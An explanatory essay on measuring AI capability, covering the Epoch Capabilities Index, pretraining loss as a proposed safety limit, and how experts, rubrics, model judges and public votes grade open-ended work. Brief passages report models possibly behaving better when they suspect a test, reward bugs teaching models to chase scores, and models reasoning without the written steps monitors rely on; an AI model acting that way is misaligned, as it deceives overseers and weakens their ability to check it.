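Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169 and a slope of 0.1, those scores would translate to 62% and 50%. On ARC-AGI, they would translate to 99.8% and 99.3%, so that benchmark could hardly tell the two models apart. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, although neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

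Small leads are uncertain. In Epoch AI's data up to the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, but each model's 90% interval was about six points wide. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

These probabilities are valid only if the formula is right and errors are random. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' errors are not random, because they can change systematically with the wording of a question, the format or the surrounding instructions. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, so the intervals probably understate the real uncertainty.

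### When the weights change the winner

A model can lead overall and still be the worse choice for a particular job, such as programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Fable 5.1's 164. It set a record of 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but on the software engineering version it scored 164, while Fable 5.1 scored 167.

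The weights in an average can decide which model ranks first, as in the earlier example of mathematics and writing. Suppose model A scores 90 on code and 50 on writing, and model B scores 70 and 68. If $w$ is the weight on code and the rest goes to writing, A scores $50 + 40w$ and B scores $68 + 2w$, so A leads only when $w$ is above about 47%. With equal weights, A leads 70 to 69, but if code counts for 40%, B leads 68.8 to 66.

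Even with equal weights, the result depends on how each test is marked. Suppose the writing graders never give less than 40 or more than 80, and someone stretches their marks to fill the range from 0 to 100. A's 50 becomes 25 and B's 68 becomes 70. B now wins by 70 to 57.5, although the graders haven't changed their opinion of either model's writing.

The ECI's weights come from a fit that gives more influence to the benchmarks that carry more information, but people still choose which benchmarks to include. If Epoch AI added four near-copies of one mathematics test, the method would count them as four separate pieces of evidence, and the index would shift towards mathematics.

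Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, but each must give a score between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards that rank models by which of two answers people prefer. Nearly all the benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component are scored automatically. A high ECI score is therefore mostly evidence about tasks whose results are easy to verify.

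### Benchmarks as voters

Combining benchmarks resembles an election in which each benchmark is a voter and ranks the models. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Planning | C | A | B |

If model A beats model B on two of three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, majority voting gives no overall ranking.

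In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully escapes this kind of problem. Suppose a rule must turn any possible set of benchmark rankings of three or more models into an overall ranking. It can't meet all three of these requirements: if every benchmark ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too; the overall order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two models; and no single benchmark always decides the result.

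Averaging scores avoids Arrow's impossibility result by using the sizes of the gaps between models, which rankings leave out. But this works only if a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each voter's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, as with the stretched writing marks.

The ECI gets its common unit by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. It doesn't meet all of Arrow's requirements either. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so adding one model can slightly shift the scores of others whose results haven't changed, and two nearly tied models could swap places. This rarely matters for models that are far apart. Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks mostly agree, so conflicts are most likely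 between models with similar scores.

### Does capability have a vertical axis?

Graphs of AI progress plot a score against time, and what the slope shows depends on the kind of scale the score uses. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences in score represent equal differences in what is measured, but the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one length can be twice another.

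Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI doesn't claim that the scale has a true zero, so nobody can use the index to say that one model is 10% more capable than another.

Even the equal intervals come from the formula and not from the data. To see this, define a new capability number $K_m = 2^{C_m/10}$, which doubles with every ten ECI points, and rescale the difficulties in the same way, as $L_b = 2^{D_b/10}$. The formula becomes

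$$\text{expected score} = \frac{K_m^{a_b}}{K_m^{a_b} + L_b^{a_b}}, \qquad a_b = \frac{10\,\alpha_b}{\ln 2}.$$

Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is converted to a new scale that doubles with every 10 ECI points, and the formula for predicting benchmark scores is adjusted to match. The predicted score for every model on every benchmark stays the same, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. But the gaps between models change. Going from 130 to 150 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 150 to 170, while on the new scale the second improvement is four times as large as the first. The best score has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which is a straight line on the ECI and a doubling about every nine months on the new scale.

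A similar conversion may explain why some graphs of AI progress look steady and others look explosive. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. A straight line on the ECI graph would then appear as exponential growth on METR's.

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and still disagree slightly in between. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. The ECI also has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but we have no comparable theory of intelligence for determining how far apart other models are.

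Any strictly increasing rescaling of the index keeps the models in the same order but can change the relative distances between their scores. Claims that general capability is growing steadily, or that one release was a bigger step than another, depend on those distances, so they need a further reason to prefer one scale.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs evidence of construct validity whenever it is meant to measure a quality that nobody can observe directly. Reasoning is one such quality, since no instrument measures it directly.

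*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divide the evidence into slightly different parts. The table applies the main parts to the ECI.

| Part | What it requires | The ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The test covers all the important aspects of the ability | Partial: it leaves out much of the work that people have to judge |
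| Ecological validity | The tasks resemble real settings | Depends on the benchmarks, few of which use complete real tasks |
| Predictive validity | The score predicts later performance outside the test | Good for other benchmarks, less clear for real work |
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with other measures of the same ability | High correlations with nearly all benchmarks, but most of these are inputs to the index |
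| Discriminant validity | The score is not closely related to measures of different abilities | Hard to test, because almost all benchmarks correlate |

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well individual benchmarks meet these standards. They used keywords, an automated screen and expert judgement to select 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what it was said to measure, which tasks it used, how those tasks were scored and what evidence supported the paper's claims.

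About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% included questions chosen because the data were easy to obtain, which can distort what a benchmark measures. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model can score well on it without being able to handle awkward numbers.

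The scoring methods also favour verifiable work. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, while 17% used a language model as a judge and 13% used human ratings. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% presented evidence of construct validity.

These figures depend on reviewers' judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also ends in 2024, before most current agent benchmarks appeared, but Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

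The review shows that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Branford and Kraft also conclude from it that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion is too strong, because a paper that presents no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, and the high correlations between benchmarks show that most of them measure something in common.

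Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the errors peculiar to individual tests, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. If 40 benchmarks each have an unrelated error of 10 points, the error in their average is about 1.6 points. But if all 40 score models that are good at short, checkable answers 5 points too high, the average for those models is also 5 points too high.

### The case for an index

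An index still has practical advantages. A single benchmark soon becomes too easy for the best models, as MMLU did. An index combines easy and hard benchmarks, so it can compare GPT-4 with models released more than three years later. It also requires little new testing, because it mostly reuses existing results, and it gives companies less room to advertise only their best scores. Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards to limit this selective reporting.

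The index also summarises many benchmark results surprisingly well. Epoch AI found that a model's ECI score closely predicts its scores on individual benchmarks, which would not happen if the benchmarks measured unrelated things. This is useful even if the correlation between benchmarks is contingent, because a buyer can predict how a model will do on a similar benchmark without knowing why the scores go together. The index can help people spot informative exceptions too, such as GPT-6 Astra's software engineering score, which stands out as low only in comparison with its overall index.

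Researchers can also use an index to study the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues combined theirs with data on the compute used to train each model, and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate doesn't depend much on the index's scale, because it compares the compute needed to reach the same level at different times.

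They also propose using the index as an early warning that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. A sudden doubling would show up despite the index's lack of a fixed scale, because any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. But rescaling can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

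A sudden change in the index could still come from the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and noted that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI plausibly links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but the first reasoning models in its data came out five months after the estimated change on the ECI. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the models of their day. If newer benchmarks don't follow the curve that the formula assumes, switching to them could bend the trend even if models kept improving at the same rate. Giving old and new models the same fixed set of tests, with a wide enough range of difficulty that no model scores near 0% or 100%, would help distinguish these explanations.

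## Can skill at predicting text stand in for general capability?

A capability index depends on which benchmarks it includes, but measuring pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, takes only a sample of text that the model hasn't seen. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan replied in December that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both of them published figures that AI companies rarely share.

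### Prediction and compression

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reads the sentence word by word and gives "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30. Their average, 2.07, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

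$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

The perplexity here is 7.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words each time.

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) describes feeding a model's probabilities into a method such as arithmetic coding, which starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next word a share equal to its probability. The share belonging to the actual next word is then divided in the same way for the word after it. For example, if "really" gets 5% of the range, "like" gets 40% of that share, and "chocolate" gets 10% of what is left, the final range is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002 wide. Any number inside it identifies the three words to someone running the same model, and writing one down takes about log₂(1/0.002),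 or 9 bits, plus a bit or two for rounding. A model that predicted the words better would leave a wider range and need fewer bits.

A compressor can also be used to predict text. If it uses 3 bits for one continuation and 5 bits for another, it implicitly assigns the first four times the probability of the second.

Predicting text well can require a lot of knowledge and skill. Being able to multiply, for example, helps in predicting what follows "17 × 24 =". Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that a program that compressed a huge collection of dialogue extremely well would have to capture which sentences are likely at each point in a conversation. By 2024 there was good evidence for the connection. Researchers compared publicly available language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text into fewer bits. But that comparison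 came before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Those models owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

Unlike a capability index, loss has a fixed unit and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model needs 10% fewer bits than another to store the same text. But a saved bit doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability, because the average gives every token the same weight, whether it is a closing bracket or the answer to a hard problem. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 6.5 bits, but the average falls by only 0.00065 bits. Whoever picks the text is still choosing weights, because they decide how often each kind of token appears.

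### Pachocki's figures

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), reports that OpenAI measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The numbers look close together because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November, according to the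 Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues for basing common limits on loss because it covers a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't max out as quickly as benchmarks do. Loss may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is itself risky.

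### Same loss, different capability

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The table lists AECI scores and model losses as 机器之心 reports them, alongside scores from Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
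|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The Claude losses are much lower only because Anthropic used its own text and units. Within each company, loss is a poor guide to the index score. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are about 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If companies had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

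The public index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, and its 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap. This is useful support, but it isn't fully independent, because both indices summarise benchmark scores and share the benchmarks' bias towards checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers should especially improve performance on those tasks, so the table may exaggerate how much more capable o3 is at other tasks.

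The pattern also holds over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

Pachocki's own post helps explain this. He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, doesn't reduce perplexity. A model that has learned to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again may be much better at solving problems without being any better at predicting the next token of someone else's code.

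Pretraining is still important. Raschka describes it as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, which later training makes accessible. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually sets a minimum on what a model can do, but not a maximum. A low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a capable model, but a high loss isn't a good reason to expect a weak one.

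### What a limit would encourage

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse by changing how quickly training slows down towards the end, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such changes need not weaken the finished model. They would also cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that.

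Several of these changes are ordinary design choices, so a developer could make them without cheating. A developer near a limit would have a reason to prefer the ones that raise its model's loss.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a way of scoring attempts), and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also raises the problem that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

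As evidence, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored how often they misbehaved, with lower scores better. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and so may have behaved better when it suspected one. The comparison is weak evidence about what a limit would do, because it covers only four models from one company. The models also differ in pretrained size, whereas the worry is about the amount of reinforcement learning.

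Better pretraining could also make models harder to supervise. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which monitoring often relies on. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Whether they will keep up is uncertain, and neither company's figures show which kind of training is riskier.

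### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

The speed-up in progress also appears at different times in loss and in the indices. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 early in 2027.

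Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching change in 2026. The Epoch index had begun rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) finds that this speedup came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

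The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the researcher Toby Ord has raised the concern and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has a total loss of 910. If the old tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91. If the new one splits it into 950, the loss per token rises to 0.96, although the model predicts the file just as well. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

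A second METR note, from 5 December, suggests why the indices didn't bend too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to work on a problem. Loss measures only the first, while benchmarks usually reward both. To use made-up numbers, suppose that in one year better prediction adds 2 points to an index and better use of tokens adds 12, and that the next year they add 9 and 5. The index rises by 14 points both times, but loss falls much faster in the second year. METR presents the note as a possible explanation that has had less review than its reports.

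The hypothesis doesn't explain why OpenAI's pretraining improved so suddenly. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes 2026 look less like a permanent change of pace. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. That fits gw's account reasonably well but doesn't rule out a real acceleration, and less than a year of data can't show whether the faster rate will last.

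### Measuring, steering and limiting with loss

Loss is most useful for comparing one company's pretrained models on the same text. Companies could make it more comparable by agreeing on a shared sample and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which would remove the tokenizer problem. The sample would have to stay out of every company's training data. It would also have to be more varied than OpenAI's, since a model can get better at predicting code without improving as much at predicting medical notes. For finished models, a capability index is a better guide because loss doesn't measure anything they learned after pretraining.

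Loss is much better for guiding improvement than a pass-or-fail checker, which gives only one result for a whole attempt. In pretraining, every token provides feedback, and a slightly better prediction lowers the loss slightly. Kaplan also values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the same qualities make it a natural target for automated research.

The case for using loss as a limit is weaker, but Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is mainly an argument against using loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They therefore disagree more about how much should depend on loss than about whether to track it.

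Loss also has an advantage over training compute, the measure that lawmakers use now. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models partly by whether training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer. Better algorithms let a company build a stronger model with the same amount of computing, and loss reflects at least the part of that improvement that happens in pretraining.

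Deciding where to set the limits would still be hard. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can forecast that a larger model will reach a loss of, say, 0.70, but they can't tell from this number whether it will be able to design a weapon or evade its monitors. Companies could reasonably agree to stop and test any model that reaches 0.70, but they would also have to test a model at 0.75 before treating it as safe.

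## How is open-ended work graded?

A developer can't tell from a model's loss whether the model can advise a patient or plan an experiment, so evaluators have to judge its work. They mostly do this by asking experts to compare finished work, applying a written rubric, using a language model as the judge, or letting the public vote.

### Experts compare finished work

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark named after gross domestic product, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts grade a public subset of 220 tasks, half of which take a professional at least five hours. An expert in the occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. A model's score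 is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates its work at least as good as the professional's. In 2025 the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model amounts to about a year of full-time work for one person.

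Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement. This sounds better than it is, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Statisticians correct for chance with

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On GDPval's scale, chance agreement is at least 50%, so 71% corresponds to 0.42 at most. Patwardhan and colleagues think the usual corrected statistics fit their win, tie and loss scores less well. Caban recommends one that does handle ordered scores, Krippendorff's alpha, and proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system may be released. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure at all. Low agreement on single comparisons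 does less harm to an average over hundreds of tasks, provided that the graders' errors are random.

Some grading errors may not be random, because experts could sometimes guess which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. GDPval also gives models precise instructions and a single attempt, whereas working out what a client wants is often a large part of a real job.

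### Rubrics break the judgement into parts

A rubric divides the grading of an answer into many small judgements. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for asking the child's age, 3 for listing the signs of an emergency and −4 for recommending aspirin. An answer that asks the age, doesn't list the emergency signs and recommends aspirin earns 1 point out of a possible 8, or 12.5%.

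*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. It grades each attempt with a rubric shaped like a tree. The top item might be "the main results have been reproduced", and it branches into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items in total. Each one passes or fails, and every item higher up gets the weighted average of the items below it, so an agent earns credit for partial progress.

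Each of these detailed rubrics took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors, and grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours. A language model could grade an attempt for about $66, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, the judge reads the code without running it, which cuts the cost to about $10. But its scores correlated only weakly with the full benchmark's (0.48 for OpenAI's o1), so they leave out much of the information the full benchmark provides.

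Splitting a grade into smaller questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is only about 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

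### Language models as judges

A model judge reads the task, one or two answers and often a rubric, then gives a score or picks a winner. On average, it can come close to human graders. OpenAI trained a judge for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas report that on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

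Researchers have started to use models instead of experts as graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value of AI work using GDPval tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. In a check of three judge models, each pair gave the same verdict in 72–77% of cases. This is moderate consistency, but models that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR^2* (2026), researchers from Tencent and several universities had a model judge grade the same answers repeatedly while they trained a model on HealthBench questions, and the verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria. Having a judge always choose its most probable next word made it more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. Consistency is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are correct.

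Model judges have several known biases. Some change their verdict when the two answers swap places, which evaluators can correct by showing the answers in both orders. Length is a bigger problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text were even more susceptible to padding than to a change of order. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, so changing the judge could change which answer wins.

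Judges also tend to favour their own output. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own text may deserve the high rating it gives. Human verdicts help to separate the two explanations. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. Experts also agreed less with one another about capable models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, but the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another was larger for OpenAI's models than for others. This is reasonable evidence of self-preference, though from a single grader.

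### Votes from the public

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a single strength $R$ and that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The method can compare models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other matchups links them.

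Votes are free and plentiful, and they cover questions benchmark designers would not have thought of. They are also less noisy than one might expect. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), users and experts agreed on 72–83% of comparisons, while two experts agreed on 79–90%. The paper attributes most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, users and experts agreed on 72% of comparisons when ties were excluded, while experts agreed with each other on 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

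Voters can be swayed by an answer's length and formatting, so Arena offers scores statistically adjusted for both. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Arena also assumes one score per model. If programmers prefer one model and poets prefer another, the overall winner depends on how many of each vote.

Close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of one Arena data set, changed which model came first. The researchers searched for the two votes that mattered most, and the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The result therefore shows how close their scores were rather than how large a typical error is.

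A more serious problem is that companies could choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million Arena comparisons up to April 2025, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To test how much a company gains by submitting several versions of a model and choosing the highest score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from the error. The best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about two standard deviations too high, an advantage of roughly 20 points until further votes correct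 it. Real variants also differ in quality, so a company can select the one that best suits Arena's voters. For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Some companies also received far more data than others. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The findings describe Arena's practices in early 2025, and its rules may have changed since.

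### What noise costs

Suppose one model succeeds on 50% of tasks and another on 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, an evaluator needs this many graded outputs from each model:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560.$$

The table shows what grading 1,560 outputs would cost with different graders. The times for a test suite and for a PaperBench expert are assumed round numbers.

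| Grader | Cost per output | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 1 second | 26 minutes |
| Expert comparison, as in GDPval | 1 hour | 1,560 hours |
| Model judge on PaperBench | $66 | About $103,000 |
| Expert on PaperBench | 20 hours | 31,200 hours |

PaperBench gives partial credit, so it might need fewer attempts, but the gap between grading with a test suite and grading with an expert would still be very large. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points between the models instead of 5 takes roughly four times as many outputs, or about 6,260. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Grading the same 220 tasks repeatedly helps less than grading new ones.

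This calculation assumes that every verdict is correct. If a grader reverses 20% of verdicts at random, the 55% model appears to succeed only 53% of the time (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2), while the 50% model's apparent success rate stays at 50%. The measured difference shrinks to three percentage points, and the number of outputs needed rises to about 4,350 per model. Grading more outputs can compensate for these random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, just as averaging benchmarks doesn't remove a bias they share.

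### Turning a rubric into a training reward

Training needs far more verdicts than measurement. One pass through 20,000 medical questions, with 16 answers to each, requires 320,000 gradings. At a minute each, experts would need more than 5,300 hours, so developers use model judges instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a method that works roughly as follows:

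1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. A model judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program converts the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
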